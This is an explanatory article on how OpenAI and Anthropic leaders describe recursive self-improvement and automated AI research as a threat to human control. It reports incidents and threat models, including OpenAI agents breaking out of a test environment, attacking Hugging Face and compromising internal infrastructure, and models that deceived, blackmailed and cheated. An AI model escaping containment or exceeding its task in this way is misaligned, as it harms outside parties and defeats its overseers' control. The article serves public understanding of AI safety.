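# AI executives on recursive self-improvement and automated AI research as a risk to human control

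## What recursive self-improvement means and how it bears on human control

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) happens when AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems, so that each generation helps build the next. For a long time the idea appeared mostly in speculative essays and science fiction, but it now comes up in accounts of daily work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. At both companies, AI agents (models that work through a task step by step, running code and checking the outcome) write software, run experiments and fix the infrastructure used to train the next model. Leaders of these companies expect this to speed up AI progress, and some have warned that it could leave people unable to control the resulting systems.

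The most extreme form is full RSI, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Neither company claims to have reached it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

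The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) varies, even within one company. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that could develop its successor autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026) used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he wrote was "starting to happen" across the industry. Both statements can be true, because the essay describes a broader process than full RSI. A reader who misses the difference could wrongly conclude that full RSI began at Anthropic over the summer. OpenAI also published a long post in September about its progress towards RSI without spelling out the acronym, as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed.

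### One turn of the development cycle

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a company chooses a direction, designs experiments, writes code, trains the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. The company then repeats the cycle with the new model available as a tool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a similar breakdown from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. AI contributes most to the middle stages and least to those at the beginning and end.

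People still choose the direction of AI research, deciding which weaknesses of the last model to address and how much computing power to give each idea. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote in August 2026, even after months of growth in every category of research work. Anthropic also reported large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals.

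How much of the design of experiments AI can take over is disputed. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

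Automation has gone furthest in writing code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, while engineers directed and reviewed its work. Anthropic reported that human review had become a bottleneck.

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Both run on large clusters of chips, where jobs can fail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance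 has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

Testing covers both what the model can do and how it behaves. AI plays a growing part in this step too. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws, and in some of the company's measurements of Claude's work, another Claude judges the results. People still decide which results to trust. Testing may be the most important step in the cycle for human control, because a flawed model that graded its own successor could let the same flaw pass.

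People still make the final decision, which is whether to release a model. They can also stop earlier, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when, after a security incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

A list of technical steps also leaves out some of the work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of people who look for new training data. Coders may soon do their jobs without writing code, but it could be a long time before an AI system can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

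### From assistance to full RSI

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Public discussion tends to treat three quite different stages of it as one.

In the first stage, people do the research and AI assists. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots, copying short snippets of code into their text editors. In the next stage, AI does most of the research. People choose the direction and judge the results, while agents receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading for this stage. In the final stage, full RSI, each version of a model produces a better one, and the people who remain concentrate on oversight and verification. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power or on how quickly AI systems discover more efficient methods.

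In late 2026 the leading companies are somewhere between assistance and human-directed automation. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as a "parallel execution layer" around researchers who decide what needs doing. That fits OpenAI's finding that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

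Some commentary overlooks these points. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, concluded that Anthropic had "largely met its own definition" of RSI. Anthropic had not met the June definition. A doubled pace does not show who chose the goals, and a company can speed up simply by buying more chips. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, wrote that Claude could run "its operating code" fifty-two times faster than eleven months before. The figure comes from a fixed exercise in which Claude speeds up code that trains one small model, and Anthropic warned against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

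The futurist Ramez Naam complains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that people use "RSI" for everything from more productive researchers to AI that bootstraps itself. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, makes a related complaint in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which separates "weak" from "strong" recursion. He agrees that giving AI control of its successors, with little or no practical human oversight, is a bad idea. But he objects that the debate moves from this narrow danger to suspicion of any use of AI to improve AI, which is a longstanding practice in the field.

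He is right about the slide, but the border between human-directed research and full RSI is less clear than the labels make it look. A manager who approves every change without reading it, because nobody can read them fast enough, is still nominally directing the work. Anthropic's trouble with code review is an early, mild case of this problem, which arises well before full RSI.

### Good's intelligence explosion

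The worry about a closed loop is much older than the AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. But Good also believed that people needed such a machine, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

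The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, omitted that proviso when he quoted the argument, but he set out its premises and distinguished Good's explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that AI systems design computer chips, and that doubling the chips' speed takes them two years. Once the designers themselves run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4), although physical limits would end the series early. Designers can become faster without becoming more intelligent, and Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent. The distinction also applies to the companies' reports. An agent that finds a bug in two hours instead of two days has made research faster, but this does not show that it can find ideas its makers would have missed,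 which Good's argument requires.

Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters", which he listed as disasters, disinclination and active prevention, that stop an intelligent system from using its capacity to build another. His argument is therefore about what machines could do if nothing stopped them, and it is consistent with people stopping them.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend and to follow human values. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Goldstein treats "alignment" as a misleading stand-in for operational control, but a misaligned system may still be under human control, for example if it has a working off switch.

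OpenAI had roughly that experience in July 2026. A swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training containers and later restored it under tighter restrictions. The shutdown worked, but it came only after the attack, so the episode is not very reassuring.

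Recursive self-improvement could weaken human control partly by speeding up AI progress. Safety tests, monitoring and legislation take people time, and a sudden jump in capabilities could come before they are ready. OpenAI recognised this as early as 2023 in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to assess the dangers of new models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

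A separate worry is that a model that builds its successor also shapes how that successor behaves. Anthropic fears that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. A slower loop would not by itself remove this danger, though it would give people more chances to inspect the models between generations. Amodei regards the outcome as a matter of choice, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something seems wrong.

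### The speakers and their claims

Chief scientists and cofounders count as executives here because they help set research directions and speak publicly for their companies. At Anthropic, the main voices are Amodei, who published essays in September and November 2026, and cofounders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. Clark wrote the June report with his colleague Marina Favaro. Kaplan, the chief scientist, gave an interview to the *Guardian* in late 2025. According to Qubit's *Megnyomnád a gombot, ami bekapcsolja az önfejlesztő mesterséges intelligenciát?* (2025), he said the decision about how much autonomy to give self-improving AI would come between 2027 and 2030 and could bring a beneficial intelligence explosion or the loss of human control.

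Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, the same day that OpenAI published *Research acceleration*. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki's essay described growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. *Research acceleration* is unsigned, so its claims belong to OpenAI as a company and not to Altman or Pachocki. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have also joined the discussion. Musk's whole reply to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

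AI executives make three kinds of claims about AI-driven research. An acceleration claim is that it makes progress faster. Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years". A control claim is that AI-driven research could weaken human control over AI, as when Amodei wrote that unchecked RSI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". A safety-benefit claim is that AI-driven research will help to solve alignment or build defences. OpenAI, for example, said that "automated research could help us solve alignment".

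These claims require different evidence. Companies can already test acceleration claims, at least roughly, by measuring their own research. Control claims are mostly forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. Safety-benefit claims depend on whether people can trust an AI system's work on alignment before anyone has solved alignment. The claims also depend on one another. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Anyone who accepts his figure has less reason to fear that AI progress will outpace human control, but still has reason to worry about inherited flaws.

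OpenAI made three compatible claims in *Research acceleration*: agentic tools were speeding up its research, more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. It gave the hoped-for safety benefit as a reason to build such a system, and the need to preserve human control as a limit on how far to go. It added that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

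## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the early signs of rapid RSI in June 2025, fifteen months before the company questioned whether it was worth pursuing. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people. He thought that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI was that people could use it to do AI research faster, and that progress would look very different if a decade of research took a year, or even a month.

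Altman was describing people with better tools and, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, did not claim that AI had begun to improve itself automatically. He distinguished the situation in 2025 from one in which an AI system rewrites its own code without help, and called the 2025 situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". "Larval" implies an early stage, and Altman gave no reason to expect development to stop there. His only figure for the speed-up came from scientists who had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence even of those scientists' own productivity, and little evidence of how fast a whole field moves.

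The essay is therefore mostly a claim that AI research will speed up. Altman did discuss safety, and he suggested solving the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misalignment was the social media feed, which exploits people's short-term preferences. But he did not describe faster AI research as dangerous or suggest that AI systems would do the alignment work. OpenAI's leaders made both points later.

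### The dates

OpenAI set out a timetable for its plan in a livestream with Altman and Pachocki on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026. These would use a large amount of computing power to speed up its researchers "meaningfully". By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher".

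He based this on the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. He estimated that models at the time could handle tasks of about five hours, citing their results in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He expected that number to rise quickly, partly because companies could let models think for much longer. He argued that it would be reasonable to use entire data centers for a scientific breakthrough that really mattered, which is far more computing power than anyone was then using on a single problem.

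Competition results are weak evidence of progress toward an automated researcher. An olympiad problem is fully specified, and a program can check the answer. A researcher often has to work out what the problem is, and may wait months to learn whether the answer was any good. A model could go from five hours to five days on tasks like olympiad problems and improve much less at research.

Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. In a summary on X, Altman wrote that the company "may totally fail at this goal" but that the possible impact made it right to tell the public. He preferred setting this target to arguing again about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he considered overloaded, would arrive. Pachocki's description contained no test that an outsider could use to decide whether a system was an automated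 AI researcher. The goal is therefore harder to check than its precise month suggests, though still easier to check than a claim about AGI.

AI that conducts research to improve itself has long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, according to The Information, which found the specific dates to be the striking part of the broadcast.

Pachocki also presented a safety strategy with five layers, ordered from the inside of the model outwards:

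- **Value alignment** concerns what the AI fundamentally cares about, and whether it keeps to its principles when its objectives are unclear or in conflict.
- **Goal alignment** concerns how it follows instructions and works with people.
- **Reliability** means that it handles easy tasks dependably and expresses uncertainty about hard ones.
- **Adversarial robustness** means that it withstands deliberate attacks by people or other AI systems.
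- **Systemic safety** covers protections that work even if the model is neither clever nor aligned, such as security and limits on the data and devices it can use.

He considered value alignment the most important layer for superintelligence. When a system works at or beyond the edge of human ability, nobody can give it complete instructions, so people have to depend on its values. He said that problem was "definitely not solved yet". His reasoning applies to the 2028 target, because a system that delivers large projects by itself will often have to make decisions its instructions don't cover.

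All three kinds of claim now appeared, though not equally strongly. Pachocki expected automated research to fundamentally change the pace of technological progress, and he asked how AI systems could help with alignment research. The control claim came up only when Altman answered a viewer's question about working with rival labs. He imagined a time when the whole world would want to "carefully study this together" before entering a phase of recursive self-improvement. He welcomed the idea but gave no date and made no commitment.

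### People in charge, people in tandem

In March 2026 Pachocki gave an interview to MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the goal had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The 2028 system would consist of many agents and would also work on problems outside AI research, in mathematics, physics, biology and even business or policy. Pachocki regarded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a very early version of it.

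"Of course, you still want people in charge and setting the goals," he said, but he expected to reach a point where there would be "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI also told the magazine that the system would handle problems too large or complex for people to cope with, which is in some tension with keeping people in charge. People can set a goal they could never reach themselves, as anyone who commissions a bridge does, but judging the finished work is harder. If nobody at OpenAI can follow how the system got its answer, their control is limited to choosing the question.

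Pachocki was more conservative about his own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he had typed all his code by hand a year earlier, without even autocomplete. AI now needed only a weekend to finish experiments that used to take him a week to code, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". He also worried that data centers might eventually do the work of entire corporations under the direction of a handful of people, which would create "extremely concentrated power". This danger differs from loss of control because those few people would still control the AI.

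Altman and Pachocki (2026) made all three claims together in *Built for broad benefit* on 8 June. They expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They called alignment a hard research problem that OpenAI would need AI's help with. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, because AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals.

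That last warning was about society as a whole, and it would be a stretch to read it as a verdict on automated AI research in particular. The essay opens with electricity reaching rural American towns, and its passage on automation concerns what will be left for people to do, which Altman and Pachocki think includes "deciding what is worth doing". Still, they applied the principle to their own plans. The automated AI researcher was to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", and they expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They also wanted an international organization that could arrange for the world to slow frontier development when necessary.

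### The summer of 2026

Kahn recounts that the July attack on Hugging Face began when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

The agents had got through the outermost of Pachocki's five layers, which is supposed to work regardless of the model's goals. The pause that followed was limited. OpenAI resumed some work under stronger controls, and between 20 July and 6 August most of its experiments with Astra-class models, its most capable, tested the new safety and security measures.

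OpenAI then published figures on what happened to the computing power. On 7 August it restricted Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total for the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by only around 2%. Restricting one model does little to slow a laboratory if its researchers can move to another. OpenAI concluded that chips barred from one use are put to another, and that debates about the pace of AI should take this into account.

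*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on a podcast released the weekend after news of the attack. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said, using the term for the point at which machines surpass people. He expected the result to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", and said that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what comes next. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed that the singularity had arrived. He noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been trying to complete a task people gave them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

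Five weeks later Altman sounded quite different in an early September interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He said models were becoming superhuman in many ways and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would from then on determine how fast OpenAI could move. At the same event he told the US commerce secretary that "people should run the future, not AI".

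Altman based his case for caution on the speed of progress. He did not want to rest it on one incident, and he rejected the suggestion that the attack had frightened him. The occasions also differed. On the podcast he was talking about life after superintelligence, while in September he was addressing the world's technology ministers at a G20 summit, with OpenAI under scrutiny and Astra about to launch. He still thought that things had "gone quite well so far". Since at least *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman has predicted a good outcome while warning of risks along the way, and he tends to stress whichever suits the conversation. His expectation that safety work would hold OpenAI back was new in September. It matters more than a change of tone because outsiders can compare it with what the company releases.

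### The intern arrives

On Sunday 6 September, which Willison called "RSI day at OpenAI", the company announced in *Research acceleration* that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. It had set that month as its target a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* compared the announcement with Altman's remarks in the livestream, where he had called the goal merely plausible.

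Whether OpenAI hit its target depends on which version of the target is used. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted AI interns that would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers. By March 2026 he was describing a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. The September definition requires only some of the tasks to be that long, and does not specify how often the system has to succeed.

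OpenAI's evidence fits the last definition better than the first. The company showed that its researchers were using agents far more and getting more tasks done with them. It was tentative about whether agents were speeding up research. It said its data were consistent with that impression, which was common inside the company, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with the individual measures. So the intern probably exists in the sense OpenAI chose in September. It is harder to tell whether the intern accelerates research as much as Pachocki hoped in 2025, and only OpenAI has assessed this so far.

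In the same document, OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" and that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capabilities. It promised to slow or stop if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it named human control and "informed democratic choices" as conditions for proceeding.

The words "yet" and "all the way" imply that the move towards RSI has already started. OpenAI also wrote that progress towards aligned RSI was important for its mission, which is consistent with its doubts about *rapid* RSI if the company wants to get there slowly and safely. The democratic condition is harder to take at face value. OpenAI said that companies should have to track their progress towards RSI publicly, and it offered its own figures as a start. This would help voters form an opinion, but OpenAI described no point at which they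 could say no, and it reported strong progress towards the 2028 target without waiting for their decision. For now, OpenAI also decides which risks are unacceptable.

### *An Alien Mind*

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, was gloomier and more specific about the future. Based on internal results, he had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", which is weaker than predicting that it will be. He then wrote more plainly that, if development continued on its current path, the systems of the next few years would probably bring further jumps at least as large as the recent ones and would increasingly drive their own development. The essay does not include the internal results, so readers have to take his word for them.

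Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was prepared. His main reason was that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimization step an enormous number of times and produces a system too complex for anyone to understand fully. He described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and said the results become harder to interpret as the models improve.

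The difficulty for alignment is generalization, because a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations it has never met. Pachocki cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. The agents respected a boundary against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned. Pachocki added that the company's main method for catching such failures, reading the model's chain of thought, was becoming less reliable.

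He regarded RSI as the natural conclusion of sustained technological progress, and wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards it. OpenAI believed that it could make its models better at mathematical research, but gave that a lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. Yet he stressed that he did not think a great acceleration of AI research was the right choice for the research community as a whole. To influence the outcome, he wanted researchers to steer the process by strengthening alignment and monitoring along the way and keeping people in the loop, and he also wanted companies to coordinate to slow down.

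Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against other AI. Kahn finds this argument circular, because it responds to powerful AI by building more powerful AI, and hard to reconcile with the call to slow down.

The charge is partly fair. The argument is not strictly circular, because the threat and the defense can be different systems. A company might need a well-aligned model to protect a power grid from someone else's badly aligned one. But the case for speed is only as strong as the threat from others. If the leading companies slowed down together, much of that threat, and so the need to hurry, would grow more slowly. The argument is strongest when the threat comes from developers who would ignore any agreement. Pachocki seems to have recognized that the argument could be abused, since he warned that the need for defense must not become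 "an excuse for recklessness".

He was also firmer than his company about outside enforcement. He wanted the voluntary safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic to become mandatory safety bars for further development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. No lab, he wrote, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". A company could agree with this and still continue at maximum speed for a few more months, or at slightly less than maximum speed for years.

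### Did OpenAI retreat from full automation?

When the June essay came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* concluded that OpenAI was "backing away from fully autonomous AI research by 2028". The company's statements on the target are listed below.

| Statement | The goal | The role of people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, OpenAI livestream | A "fully automated AI researcher" | None mentioned in the target |
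| March 2026, Pachocki to Heaven | "A whole research lab in a data center" | "In charge and setting the goals" |
| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | AI may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | Working "in tandem" with AI |
| September 2026, OpenAI | "An automated AI researcher" | "Human supervision" |
| September 2026, Pachocki | An automated AI researcher that helps with alignment | Part of the "self-improvement loop", in ways still to be found |

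The Decoder reported the original goal as a "fully autonomous" researcher that could run independent projects, which was a fair summary of what Pachocki said on the livestream. The June wording dropped "fully" and referred to only a significant fraction of the research.

In October, however, Pachocki described what a single system would be able to do, while in June he and Altman estimated how much of the company's research such systems would be doing. Both could come true, since a laboratory might have a fully automated researcher and still leave part of its work to people. The June essay also still listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three goals. And Pachocki had already insisted in March that people remain in charge, when nobody suspected a retreat.

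The change between June and September is less obvious and arguably goes in the opposite direction. A person who works in tandem with an AI system contributes to the research, whereas a supervisor may only approve it. OpenAI probably did not compare the two phrases, so the change is weak evidence that it plans to shrink the human role. But "human supervision" is broad enough to cover both a team that reads every experiment before it runs and one person who glances at a weekly summary.

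It is also unclear who will choose the research questions. Kahn says the 2028 system could set its own, but that is his description, not OpenAI's, and it conflicts with what Pachocki told MIT Technology Review. OpenAI said in September that people "still set our research priorities," but neither of that day's posts contains a promise that they will in 2028. Pachocki wrote only of "finding ways for people to remain part" of the loop, which suggests that he did not yet know what their part would be.

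The Decoder's headline claim was therefore too strong. OpenAI kept its target date and its plan for an automated AI researcher, but changed how it talked about the people around it. The site was more justified in leaving open whether the reasons were technical or social, and in remarking that a call for the power to slow down fit poorly with such ambitious goals.

### Limits on superintelligence

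OpenAI kept releasing models in the autumn. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the mid-November releases. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei called for a speed limit on self-improvement, Altman and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman published a short post on human control.

Altman and Brockman wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they hoped AI labs would agree on these limits and require safeguards before each increase.

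Their reason, which was new for OpenAI, was that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In June 2025 Altman's plan had been to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence as widely as possible. By November 2026 he no longer thought that solving alignment was enough. Their argument is the clearest claim he made about control in the period, and it would apply even if automated researchers solved alignment completely.

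Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone were in a position to do something about it. The criticism has some force, because Altman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But one company stopping alone would not stop its rivals, which is presumably why he and Brockman also addressed the other labs.

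Reece sees a difference of emphasis between the two companies: Amodei cares how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care how far ahead of people it gets. This reading is useful, but the two concerns overlap in practice, because a ceiling that rises only when safety techniques have been shown to work also limits how fast AI advances. The companies differ more on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A ceiling on intelligence places no such restriction on models below it, so a company could respect the ceiling and still give those models as much of its AI research as it liked.

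The post was at best an indirect reply to Amodei. Reece noticed that Altman and Brockman mentioned OpenAI's practice of publishing its models' perplexity and clearly wanted Anthropic to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI was proposing it as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and would let outsiders compare one generation of models with the next, provided that companies used the same text. But it mainly captures what a model gains from pretraining. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at research while its perplexity hardly changes.

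Altman and Brockman's limit would require a measure of how smart an AI system is relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already explained in September why this is hard to measure. He wrote that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that as AI overtakes people in one area after another, it becomes "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is".

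## Anthropic's account of AI that builds its successor

Anthropic's leaders expected AI to help build better AI well before any of them called for a slowdown because of it. In January 2026 Amodei cited this process mainly to explain why very capable AI might arrive soon. By November he wanted a law to stop companies from taking it to its extreme.

### A forecast about speed

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. The January essay surveys the dangers of "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run in millions of copies. He made the prediction while discussing when such AI would exist. AI was already speeding up work on the next model by writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that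 extrapolating from past progress probably underestimated future progress.

Amodei listed five dangers: AI systems with goals of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. Self-improvement was not among them. Loss of control falls under the first, where his concern was how companies train their models. He called training "more an art than a science" and noted that it had already produced models that deceived, blackmailed and cheated. If enough odd behaviors turn up in systems that are intelligent, persistent and hard to control, he argued, some of them will be destructive. This argument also applies to a powerful model that people built without any help from AI. In this argument, self-improvement matters to human control because it makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

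Amodei gave a similar account at Davos the same month, when an interviewer asked whether he stood by his earlier forecast that AI would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he had imagined that companies would make models good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster. He guessed that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He was less sure how quickly the loop would close after that, because AI can't speed up some parts of the process, such as chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. He could easily imagine it taking a few years but found anything longer very hard to imagine.

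Hassabis, answering the same question, said that a loop without people in it would carry risks. Amodei also spoke of danger at Davos, but he blamed companies that race each other and go "so fast that there's no guardrails".

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had already linked self-improvement to control in his *Guardian* interview in late 2025, before Amodei, the chief executive, built a policy on that view. During 2026, what Amodei emphasized and asked for therefore probably changed more than what Anthropic's leaders believed.

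In January, Amodei wanted limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be necessary, but said it would take "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was affirming his commitment to racing and ruling out doing much about it, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. That fairly describes Amodei's January position, but he had also said what would change his mind, so readers can later check whether he kept to it.

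### Clark's odds

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Clark saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported a second estimate of about 30% by 2027.

If Clark's two estimates both refer to the end of the year, he gave a 70% chance that no such model would exist by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance that the first would appear during 2028. So if 2027 ended without one, the chance of seeing one in 2028 would be 30/70, or about 43%. That is higher than the 30% he gave to the whole period before 2028, which fits his remark to Axios that, "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

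It is less clear what Clark was forecasting, because the press described it differently. Axios described a model that fully trains its successor. Hindustan Times described a system *capable* of creating its successor with no human involvement. TechRadar quoted Clark's description of a system that a person could tell to "make a better version of yourself".

These are different events. A model could run an entire training job on a design that people had worked out, which would count as training a successor but hardly as creating one. Capability also differs from use, as in Chalmers's argument, since a company could own a system able to build its successor and never order it to do so. Someone could accept Clark's odds and still think that people will remain in control in 2029.

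The number is also a personal judgement, and nobody had a good way to measure how close the event was. In the same week, Anthropic's in-house institute published a research agenda in which, TechRadar reported, it asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research and whether such measurements could give early warning of recursive self-improvement.

### Three futures

A month later, Clark and Favaro described three scenarios in Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, but gave no odds.

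| Future | What AI does | What people do | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Stays near its current abilities, which spread through the economy | Much the same research work as now | A missing idea, or too few chips and too little energy |
| Gains compound | Most of the work of AI development | Set directions and judge results | Whatever AI has not sped up, such as human review |
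| Full RSI | Designs and builds its own successors | Oversee and verify | Computing power, and how fast AI finds more efficient methods |

Favaro and Clark thought the first future unlikely and the second likely. They wrote that every capability Anthropic could measure had followed the same upward curve, and that they had not yet seen it bend. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they acknowledged, an apparent exponential may turn out to be the first half of an S-curve, and the two look alike until the S-curve bends.

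Much depends on whether AI can learn what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Favaro and Clark raised an objection to their own account, that if humans still do the work that counts, Claude is only a capable assistant. They answered that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never developed good taste, they argued, researchers who spent most of their time choosing directions would each guide far more work than before. They also suggested that models might eventually acquire taste, just as models learned to explain jokes.

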